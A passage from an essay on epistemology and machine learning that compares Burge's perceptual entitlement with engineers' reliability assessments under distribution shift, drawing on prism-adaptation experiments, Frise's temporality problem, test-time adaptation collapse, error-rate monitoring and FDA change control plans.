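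Because Salaudeen and colleagues searched for images that would produce a negative correlation, they guarded against a coincidental result by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero for the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. In photographs from wildlife cameras, the overall correlation was 0.89, but it was −0.77 for 1,000 selected images. Those included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, whereas the images left out looked more like the training set, with bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. The effect was much smaller in some other datasets. The search also requires the correct labels for the new images, so a hospital couldn't use it to identify the affected patients before testing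 anyone.

A likely cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that improves a model's predictions in one environment and worsens them in another. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow. Such a model would mislabel a camel in a meadow. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading benchmarks show accuracy on the line, where models that do better in the old environment also do better in the new one, because they contain no shifts that make such patterns harmful. If so, the benchmarks overstate how well old accuracy predicts new accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data and irrelevant features can together make the correlation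 between old and new accuracy negative, and that larger datasets may make this worse.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines shifts in which the link between the data's source and the correct label changes, as with the hospital marker in the pneumonia example. It measures accuracy on the group that the model handles worst. Over five training runs with different random seeds, a model's accuracy before the shift was a poor guide to its accuracy afterward, but the size of the shift was a good guide. This suggests that a hospital might learn more by asking how the link between the marker and pneumonia has changed than by rechecking the old scores.

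Accuracy in the old environment is a better predictor when the change is milder. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), it was the best predictor of performance on corrupted images, though not in every case. In other tests, models with similar accuracy in the old environment performed very differently in the new one, and the geometry of their internal representations predicted which would do well. That geometry is evidence about how a model operates now, and a duplicate with no training history would have the same geometry.

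Even a small change can matter, however. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compares 23 language models' answers to benchmark questions with their answers to reworded versions that have the same meaning. The rewording is a covariate shift because it changed the questions but not the correct answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, replacing words lowered accuracy by 7.72 percentage points on average, while changing the sentence structure lowered it by 1.64 points. The rewording also changed the models' ranking, and larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU.

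Some methods try to estimate accuracy in the new environment from unlabelled cases, for example by using the model's confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) explains that these methods are weak because all their evidence comes from the model under test, and the shift may have biased that model's outputs. Bea made a similar mistake when she counted each berry that looked red as a success for her eyesight.

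### The engineer and the shepherd

Smart and colleagues mention dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light much more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. They still find water the same way, but doing so is now dangerous wherever there is oil. An engineer with a model in this situation would say they had to reassess its reliability. Smart and colleagues recommend restricting the domains in which people treat a model as reliable and periodically checking that it still fits the population it is used for.

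Burge seems to reach the opposite conclusion about perception. On his view, the shepherd's entitlement depends on her reliability in the clear valley, so she keeps it when she moves to the coast full of mirages, even though her accuracy about distant animals falls from 95 to 40 per cent.

We can describe her move in the same terms as the filter's. Let x be the light that reaches her eyes and y what is in front of her. On the coast, a mirage may produce the light that a sheep would have produced in the valley, so P(y | x) has changed. If each pattern of light still reaches her as often as before, the divergence is zero and the whole difference is in λ. She then couldn't discover the change by looking more carefully, just as the filter's makers couldn't discover a change of this kind by reading unlabelled email. Someone whose brain has been moved to a vat is in the same position but loses more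 accuracy.

The engineer and Burge can accept both of the shepherd's figures. The engineer, like the neighbour deciding whether to send a dog, needs a forecast and so uses 0.40, while Burge is assessing the shepherd's competence. He distinguishes a belief's success as a representation, which requires only truth, from its warrant. When the shepherd mistakes a mirage for a sheep, her belief is false but can still be warranted.

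Her present surroundings still matter for Burge. Suppose she sees a real sheep on the coast. Her belief that it is a sheep is true and, on his account, warranted. But if most of what she takes for sheep there are mirages, she seems to be right by luck, and Burge accepts that this kind of luck rules out knowledge. He can therefore say that on the coast she lacks knowledge but keeps her entitlement. An engineer could accept this and still tell her neighbour not to rely on her reports.

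A conflict arises only when someone turns the engineer's practice into a theory of warrant. Smart and colleagues do this when they use reliabilism to explain belief in a model's output and then limit reliability to particular domains. If the same standard applies to the shepherd, she loses her warrant when she reaches the coast, even if she never finds out. Burge denies this, and separating trustworthiness from competence won't settle the dispute, because it is about which distribution determines warrant. But the advice to reassess a model holds either way, because a hospital needs to know how reliable its model is now even if Burge is right about perception.

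Burge's argument also doesn't show that classifier labels that were warranted at the old hospital are still warranted at a new one. It starts from how perceptual states get their content, and a doctor's belief based on a printed label isn't perceptual in his sense.

People also treat classifiers and eyesight differently when they know the environment has changed. An engineer has good reason to retest a model as soon as it moves to a new hospital, before anyone reports a mistake. A traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar town doesn't test her eyes, and this seems reasonable. The available evidence probably best explains the difference. Her eyesight has worked in almost every place she has been, whereas classifiers have often done badly in new places. Burge wouldn't require her to have this evidence to be entitled to her beliefs, but it explains why the journey alone gives her no reason to doubt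 them.

### Learning about the change

Suppose a fisherman whom the shepherd has reason to trust tells her about the mirages. Her eyesight is still right 40 per cent of the time, but she now has a reason to doubt it. Burge holds that a perceptual warrant is enough for knowledge only if there are no counter-warrants, and the fisherman's testimony is one. Burge and the engineer now agree that she shouldn't believe there is a sheep on the headland just because she sees one there.

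The warning gives her reason to doubt only some of her beliefs. Mirages occur at a distance, so she can still trust her eyes about the dog at her feet. But she has reason to doubt what she remembers seeing on the coast, and if she can't tell which memories date from the valley, she has some reason to doubt those too. Like the story Jones's parents invented about his amnesia, the warning would have the same effect if it were false.

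What she learns has to bear on the belief in question. Suppose the clinic's manager writes to its doctors, "We have rechecked the test on our new patients, and it is still 90 per cent accurate." This is true, but it gives the doctors no reason to doubt a positive result. For that, they need to know that only 5 per cent of their patients now have the disease.

A doctor who knows about the shift can correct for it. Before the test, the odds that her patient is ill are 1 to 19. A positive result is nine times as likely from an ill person as from a healthy one, so it raises the odds to 9 to 19, and she can be well justified in believing that the patient has about a 32 per cent chance of being ill. A second positive result, from an equally accurate test with independent errors, would raise the odds to 81 to 19, or 81 per cent. The test and the patients are the same as before she learned about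 the shift, but her belief is better because she now takes the frequency of the disease into account.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. The warden who moved the camera to the wood can ignore the dark photographs, because the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on the well-lit ones, which make up a fifth of the pictures taken there. For a concept shift, calculations from the old results are not enough. The new user has to mark some of her newsletters as spam, and the shepherd has to walk out to the headland to check whether the sheep is there.

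## Systems that adapt after the change

When the new user marks her newsletters as spam, the filter's makers can use those labels to change the filter. Adaptation is a change in a system caused by the cases it meets in use. A distribution shift changes the cases a system faces, and adaptation then changes the system itself, so both s and D in R(s, D) may have changed since anyone last measured reliability. People also adapt, sometimes within minutes.

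### Throwing through prisms

A wedge prism bends light sideways, so objects seen through it appear to the left or right of their true position. In *Throwing while looking through prisms. I. Focal olivocerebellar lesions impair adaptation*, Martin, Keating and colleagues (1996) had people throw balls of clay at a target while wearing such prisms. Healthy people first threw to one side, in the direction of their gaze, but learned to hit the target with practice.

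Spang, Wischhusen and Fahle (2017), in *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation*, measured how complete this learning is. People wore prisms that shifted their view about 16° to the right or left, and threw softballs at a small blue spot on a wall two metres away. Each ball stuck where it landed, so the thrower could see her error. With rightward prisms, the first throw landed on average 14.0° to the right, about half a metre from the spot. The average error fell to 1.05° after 120 throws and about 0.6° after 240. When people took off the rightward prisms, their first throw landed on average 11.0° to the left, although they now saw the spot where it really was. With leftward prisms, the first throw landed on average 12.7° to the left, and the first throw after removal landed 10° to the right. The error after removal faded with further practice.

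We can turn these errors into reliabilities by counting a throw as correct if it lands within 5° of the spot, or about 17 centimetres to either side. Before the prisms, a person's throws had a standard deviation of about 2.2°. If this spread stays the same and follows a bell curve, the reliabilities for rightward prisms are roughly as follows.

| Stage | Average error | Share of throws within 5° |
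|---|---|---|
| Before the prisms | About 0° | 98% |
| First throw with the prisms | 14.0° to the right | Almost none |
| After 120 throws with the prisms | 1.05° to the right | 96% |
| First throw without the prisms | 11.0° to the left | Less than 1% |

The first and last rows describe the same person looking at the same spot through the same air. She was reliable under these conditions an hour ago but no longer is, because she has since become reliable under different ones. Neither her environment nor the fact that she had adapted would be enough on its own to predict her next throw.

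These results measure throws, which aren't beliefs, and they don't show how the spot looks to a person who has adapted. Spang and colleagues cite evidence that adaptation doesn't transfer between throwing and pointing, or even between fingers of the same hand, so practice with the prisms can't simply correct a person's eyesight. She may throw accurately through the prisms and still point to the wrong place. Spang and colleagues also tested 20 people who pointed at a target from under an opaque table and saw their fingertip only at the end of each movement. On average, their first attempt with the prisms was off by 10.5°, and their first attempt without them was off by 7.8° in the opposite direction.

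Lack of practice doesn't fully explain the small error that remained in throwing, since curves fitted to each person's throws levelled off at an average of 0.8° from the target. Spang and colleagues suggest that the brain can evaluate errors only to a limited extent when movements vary so much. For instance, the average of four throws has a standard error of 1.1°, so a control system that used only the last four could not easily distinguish a steady error of 1° from chance.

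Two people can also do equally well through the prisms after adapting in different ways. One might deliberately aim to one side (strategic calibration) and make no error when the prisms come off, while the other might undergo a change in the relation between her vision and her movements (spatial alignment) and make a large error. In *Sex-related differences in motor learning and performance*, Moreno-Briseño, Díaz and colleagues (2010) asked 154 people to throw 25 balls before, during and after wearing prisms that shifted the target by about 60 centimetres. Men and women reduced their errors at similar rates, but women made larger errors after removing the prisms. The researchers suggest that spatial alignment plays a larger part in women, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

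The ability to adapt can also vary independently of accuracy. According to Moreno-Briseño and colleagues, people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease throw erratically even without prisms, but adapt at a largely normal rate. Martin and colleagues found that damage to the olivocerebellar system, which connects part of the brainstem with the cerebellum, impairs adaptation. So a person's accuracy before a change may be a poor guide to how well she will do after it.

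### A record that no longer fits

Suppose a classifier has labelled 9,000 photographs from its old environment with 95 per cent accuracy and 1,000 from a new one with 70 per cent accuracy. Its overall accuracy is (8,550 + 700) / 10,000, or 92.5 per cent. It then adapts to the new environment but, like the throwers, becomes less accurate in the old one.

| | Old cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 95% | 70% |
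| After adaptation | 80% | 90% |

The record of 92.5 per cent is an accurate count of past successes, but the adapted classifier can't match it on any mixture of old and new cases. It gets 90 per cent if all the cases are new, and every old case lowers the expected score. On the mixture that produced the record, nine old cases to one new, it would get 81 per cent. Waiting for more results would correct the record only slowly, since after another 15,000 new cases at 90 per cent, the pooled figure would still be 91 per cent.

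A sensible user would count only the cases after the classifier adapted. But someone who thinks that warrant depends on reliability needs a general reason to discard the earlier cases. That reason must also apply to eyesight and memory, which have no particular day from which to start a new count.

### Past, present or future?

Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, calls this the temporality problem. In his example, storm forecasting is more accurate now that forecasters have better instruments, but may become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. We can't say whether it is reliable until we know which forecasts count. Reliabilists rarely specify this. Goldman once imagined that wishful thinking was reliable because a benevolent demon, lazy until now, was about to start making wishes come true. He didn't say whether the demon's future work would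 already justify wishful beliefs.

Frise sets out five possible answers. To compare them, suppose the adapted classifier labels another 10,000 new photographs, 90 per cent of them correctly, and is then retired. Suppose too that its accuracy is steady within each stretch. The table gives the percentage score that each answer assigns to the classifier after 5,000, 9,500 and 15,000 photographs.

| Frise's name | What counts | 5,000 | 9,500 | 15,000 |
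|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduring | The running record at every point, so its lowest value matters | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Opportune | The total record at one special time, here the end of use | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Period | One fixed stretch, here the 1,000 cases before adaptation | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Historical | The record so far | 95 | 93.7 | 91.7 |
| Proximate | Cases near the time in question | 95 | 70 | 90 |

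If warrant requires 85 per cent reliability, only the proximate account has the classifier failing during the bad stretch and passing before and after it. The historical account scores it at 93.7 per cent while three labels in ten are wrong. On the first three accounts, whether an early label is warranted may depend on what happens long afterwards.

Frise argues that counting a process's distant past or future record would also let us learn history and predict the future without empirical evidence. Suppose our remote ancestors guessed often, and unconscious visual information made most of their guesses correct. Guessing might then have a good record overall. But we are confident that guesses aren't justified, so if justification depends on the whole record, we could infer that this never happened. Similarly, we are confident that perception justifies beliefs, so if its future record counts,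 we could infer that billions of people won't one day spend their lives in machines that feed them false experiences. Frise thinks it absurd that we could learn such things from a theory of justification.

Burge can avoid the second inference. People in those machines would make mistakes outside the environment that gave their perceptual states their content, so their mistakes wouldn't count against our perception now. But his account still connects present entitlement with past accuracy, and he accepts some inferences from one to the other. Anyone who shares Frise's reaction will find that a weakness.

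The proximate account does not depend on the distant past or future, but it makes justification unstable. Suppose it assesses a process over 200 cases and requires an 85 per cent success rate. A process with 170 successes passes and one with 169 fails, so a single belief can determine whether every belief from that process, including itself, is justified. If the success rate stays near the threshold, justification can come and go. In Frise's example, Maria watches a sunset and continually forms the belief that the sun is still setting. Her belief could be justified one moment and unjustified the next because of a few mistakes she has never heard of, even though everything she can see stays the same.

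These objections are strongest if reliability is a count of actual successes, but R(s, D) is a probability. For a particular version of a classifier and a particular distribution, one more mistake changes our estimate of R but not R itself. Time matters only because it affects which version is in use and which distribution is relevant. Frise replies that, even if reliability is a probability, we would still need to decide which past outputs are a guide to it. That is true, but the decision is fairly easy for the classifier. The best guide to the adapted version's accuracy on new photographs is how that version has done on similar photographs. The 92.5 per cent record contains no such cases.

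This answer doesn't remove every sharp boundary, since a reliabilist who sets a minimum for R must still treat values just above and just below it differently. It also doesn't settle which distribution matters for warrant, which is what Burge and the engineer disagreed about in the shepherd's case.

### When is it a new process?

Starting a fresh count after a system adapts assumes that the adaptation has produced a new process. Frise distinguishes his problem from the generality problem, because even if we know which type of process produced a belief, we still need to know which of its past and future uses count toward its reliability. One could combine the problems by including dates in the type, such as "visual experience between 2000 and 2034", but he points out that people don't ordinarily classify processes that way.

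A change in how the system works is a better reason than a date to assess its earlier and later periods separately. Lyons identifies a process by its algorithm and its parameters, so on this account a thrower who starts responding to the same view with a different movement is using a different process. Burge also allows that the same type of belief may have warrant at one time and lack it at another because the person's competence has become more or less reliable.

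Adaptation is usually gradual, so it is hard to say when one process has replaced another. If every small adjustment creates a new process, then 120 throws made while looking through prisms involve up to 120 processes, each with a record of one throw, from which we could learn little. If we ignore the adjustments, we have a single process whose record combines the first throw, which missed by half a metre, with the last, which landed close to the target.

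We can avoid this choice by also assessing the procedure that makes the adjustments. The thrower throws, sees where the ball lands and corrects her next throw. This procedure stays roughly the same while her aim changes, and across many people it reduces an error of 14° to about 1° in 120 throws. Goldman similarly assesses second-order processes, which produce methods rather than beliefs. Her present aim determines how likely the thrower's next throw is to land near the spot, but the procedure is a better guide to how she will do after an hour with different prisms.

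A system can be unreliable now even if its procedure for correcting errors is good, and the reverse is also possible. A badly adapted thrower with a good procedure will soon improve, while an accurate thrower who can't correct her errors will remain accurate only as long as nothing changes. The present version matters more to someone who has to act on the next output, so improvements the system hasn't made yet don't give that person warrant to believe what it outputs today.

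### The same outputs, now correct

The throwers became accurate again by throwing differently. On Burge's account, accuracy can also return while outputs stay the same, because long association with a new environment can change what a perceptual system represents.

Recall Ivo, whose visual state V represents thin shadows. Suppose his descendants move into caves with many cracks and few thin shadows. Cracks now cause 98 of every 100 occurrences of V, and shadows cause the other two. At first V still represents shadows, so it is right 2 per cent of the time. After many generations, V may come to represent cracks, and would then be right 98 per cent of the time. The descendants' eyes would still produce V in response to the same patterns of light. In the formula for R, the system and the distribution would be the same as just after the move, and only the standard of correctness, c, would have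 changed.

It is hard to say when V stops representing shadows and starts representing cracks. No single encounter with a crack could replace the long pattern of causal relations that gave V its content. If we chose a date, V would be almost always wrong the day before and almost always right the day after, though nothing noticeable had happened in between. More plausibly, there is a period when V doesn't definitely represent either, and its reliability may then have no definite value. V might also come to represent something broader, such as a thin dark mark, in which case it would be right about both shadows and cracks.

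Frise could object that warrant again depends on an arbitrary boundary. But this boundary is less troubling than the one that affected Maria, because a few recent cases won't reverse a pattern built up over generations. V's content therefore won't switch back and forth while someone looks at a wall. The first generation in the caves is a harder problem for Burge. If V was reliable about shadows in the old environment, these people are entitled to believe that they see shadows, although 98 per cent of those beliefs are false. Their distant descendants are likewise entitled to believe that they see cracks, but most of their beliefs are true.

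The meaning of a software label can change on an exact date. The British robin classifier was right about only 20 per cent of the photographs in the earlier example, because the rest showed American robins. If an American museum takes over the file on Monday and announces that "robin" now means the American species, the same labels are right for 80 per cent of the photographs. The museum's decision helps American readers but doesn't make the file better at finding British robins. Likewise, V's new content wouldn't help anyone in the caves find a shadow.

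### Adapting without answers

The throwers could see where each ball landed. A classifier in use often gets no such feedback, because nobody labels the photographs. Test-time adaptation is a family of methods that nevertheless keep adjusting a model, using only the new inputs. A well-known method called TENT does this by reducing the model's uncertainty, which it measures by entropy. If the model gives each possible label y a probability p(y), the entropy is

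H = −Σ p(y) · ln p(y).

A photograph that the bird classifier rates 60 per cent wren and 40 per cent robin has an entropy of about 0.67. At 90 and 10 per cent, the entropy is about 0.33, and it is zero if one label has all the probability. The method repeats a short cycle:

1. A batch of unlabelled photographs arrives.
2. The model assigns probabilities to the labels for each photograph.
3. The method calculates the average entropy over the batch.
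4. It changes some of the model's settings slightly in the direction that lowers this average.
5. The changed model handles the next batch, and the cycle starts again.

Lowering the entropy of a model's predictions can work if the shift has made the model less confident but its top prediction is still usually right. For example, if mist makes the model give most wrens only a 60 per cent probability of being wrens, lowering the entropy raises that probability. Because the model uses the same settings for every photograph, the change may also correct the predictions for some wrens that had fallen just below 50 per cent.

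The same step strengthens mistakes. If the model rates a *robin* 60 per cent likely to be a wren, the entropy is again 0.67, and the model can reduce it by becoming more confident that the bird is a wren. Because the settings are shared, this also raises the probability of "wren" for similar robins, in some cases to above 50 per cent. In the next batch, the model starts with more wrong answers and becomes more confident in those too. Eventually it may label every bird "wren" with complete confidence. Its entropy is then zero, the lowest possible value, so the method has fully met its target even though the classifier is useless. Some other methods have a similar weakness because they treat the model's own answers as correct labels.

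Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues deliberately produced such a collapse in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). They used TENT on slightly noisy images but made each adjustment far too large. After a few steps, the model assigned every image to the same class. With a suitable step size, the model's answers stayed varied and its error stayed within the limit they had set. Both models started from the same settings and received the same kind of images, but each batch changed the collapsed model more.

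### Monitoring a model that keeps changing

Schirmer and colleagues propose an alarm for models of this kind. Before use, they measure the original model's error on labelled cases from the old environment and choose how much extra error to tolerate, usually five percentage points. During use, they estimate the average error so far, based on the version of the model that handled each batch. The alarm goes off when they can be confident that this average exceeds the original error by more than the tolerated amount.

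The new cases are unlabelled, so their error rate has to be inferred indirectly. The monitor flags any case in which the model's highest probability is too low. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model answered 8 per cent of the old cases correctly but with probabilities low enough to be flagged, and that the monitor now flags 30 per cent of the new cases. If correct but flagged answers still make up no more than 8 per cent of the new cases, then at least 22 per cent of the new answers are wrong. The method's actual assumption is a little weaker, because it allows correct but flagged answers to exceed 8 per cent, provided that unflagged errors are at least as numerous as the excess.

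A fixed threshold would soon fail, because TENT makes a model more confident whether or not its answers are right. So after each change, the researchers run the new version on 1,000 old labelled cases and choose the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This also helps explain how the monitor can catch a collapsed model that is fully confident. Such a model gets almost all the old cases wrong, so the best threshold would probably flag nearly everything.

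The monitor also has to allow for repeated checking. Someone who calculates an ordinary 95 per cent bound after every batch will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Schirmer and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, whose bounds have a chosen probability of all holding, however many times they are checked. In their experiments, they cap the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm at 20 per cent, provided the assumption about flagged cases holds.

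The researchers tested the alarm with several adaptation methods. On heavily distorted images, it went off within 25 steps for every method. It also detected a harmful shift in yearbook portraits. It stayed silent on ordinary images and on satellite pictures from later years, where the error rose but remained within the limit. When the researchers increased the distortion gradually, the error took longer to exceed the limit with TENT, but still exceeded it. A simpler monitor, which used the model's uncertainty as its error rate, missed the problem in all but one case in this test.

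The alarm sometimes failed with methods that adapt only a model's last layer, because they changed the model's uncertainty so that it hid the difference between right and wrong answers. For these methods, measuring how far each image was from the model's typical example of a class worked better. Checking whether the method's assumption holds for a new stream of cases still requires labels. The researchers also warn that the alarm may come too late where delay is very harmful.

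The guarantee limits false alarms, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor detects every failure. For example, the monitor would miss the spam filter's mistakes about newsletters, because the new user's unlabelled email looks the same as the old user's.

Frise's question also matters in practice here, because the monitor averages over the whole period of use. Suppose a model is wrong 10 per cent of the time for 200 equal batches, then collapses and is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. Its average error passes 15 per cent after 12 more batches. If it had worked well for 2,000 batches first, this would take 118. The collapsed model is equally bad in both cases, but the longer good record delays the alarm. An engineer who cares about the next answer would do better to watch a recent stretch as well, although an estimate from fewer cases is less certain.

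### Approving a way of changing

Regulators face a similar choice about what to assess. If they approve only one version of a medical classifier, its maker needs permission for every significant change, and patients may have to wait for improvements. If they approve the product regardless of later changes, the evidence for the original version may soon be irrelevant. The US Food and Drug Administration offers a middle course, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, a maker that follows the plan can make those changes without applying again.

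Under such a plan, the test of each new version does much of what the thrower's view of the ball did for her. The maker of the pneumonia classifier might, for example, retrain it every three months and release the new version only if it passes a test on fresh, labelled X-rays. If retraining produces a good version 80 per cent of the time, and the test passes 99 per cent of good versions and 2 per cent of bad ones, the maker would release 792 good versions and 4 bad ones out of 1,000 retrainings. About 99.5 per cent of released versions would then be good, compared with 80 per cent without the test.

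A doctor who knows these figures has good reason to trust a new version before it has its own record at her hospital. The strength of that reason depends on how well the test X-rays represent her patients. If the maker used the same X-rays every quarter and adjusted the classifier until it passed, or if the hospital began to admit many more patients over eighty, the 99.5 per cent figure would no longer apply.
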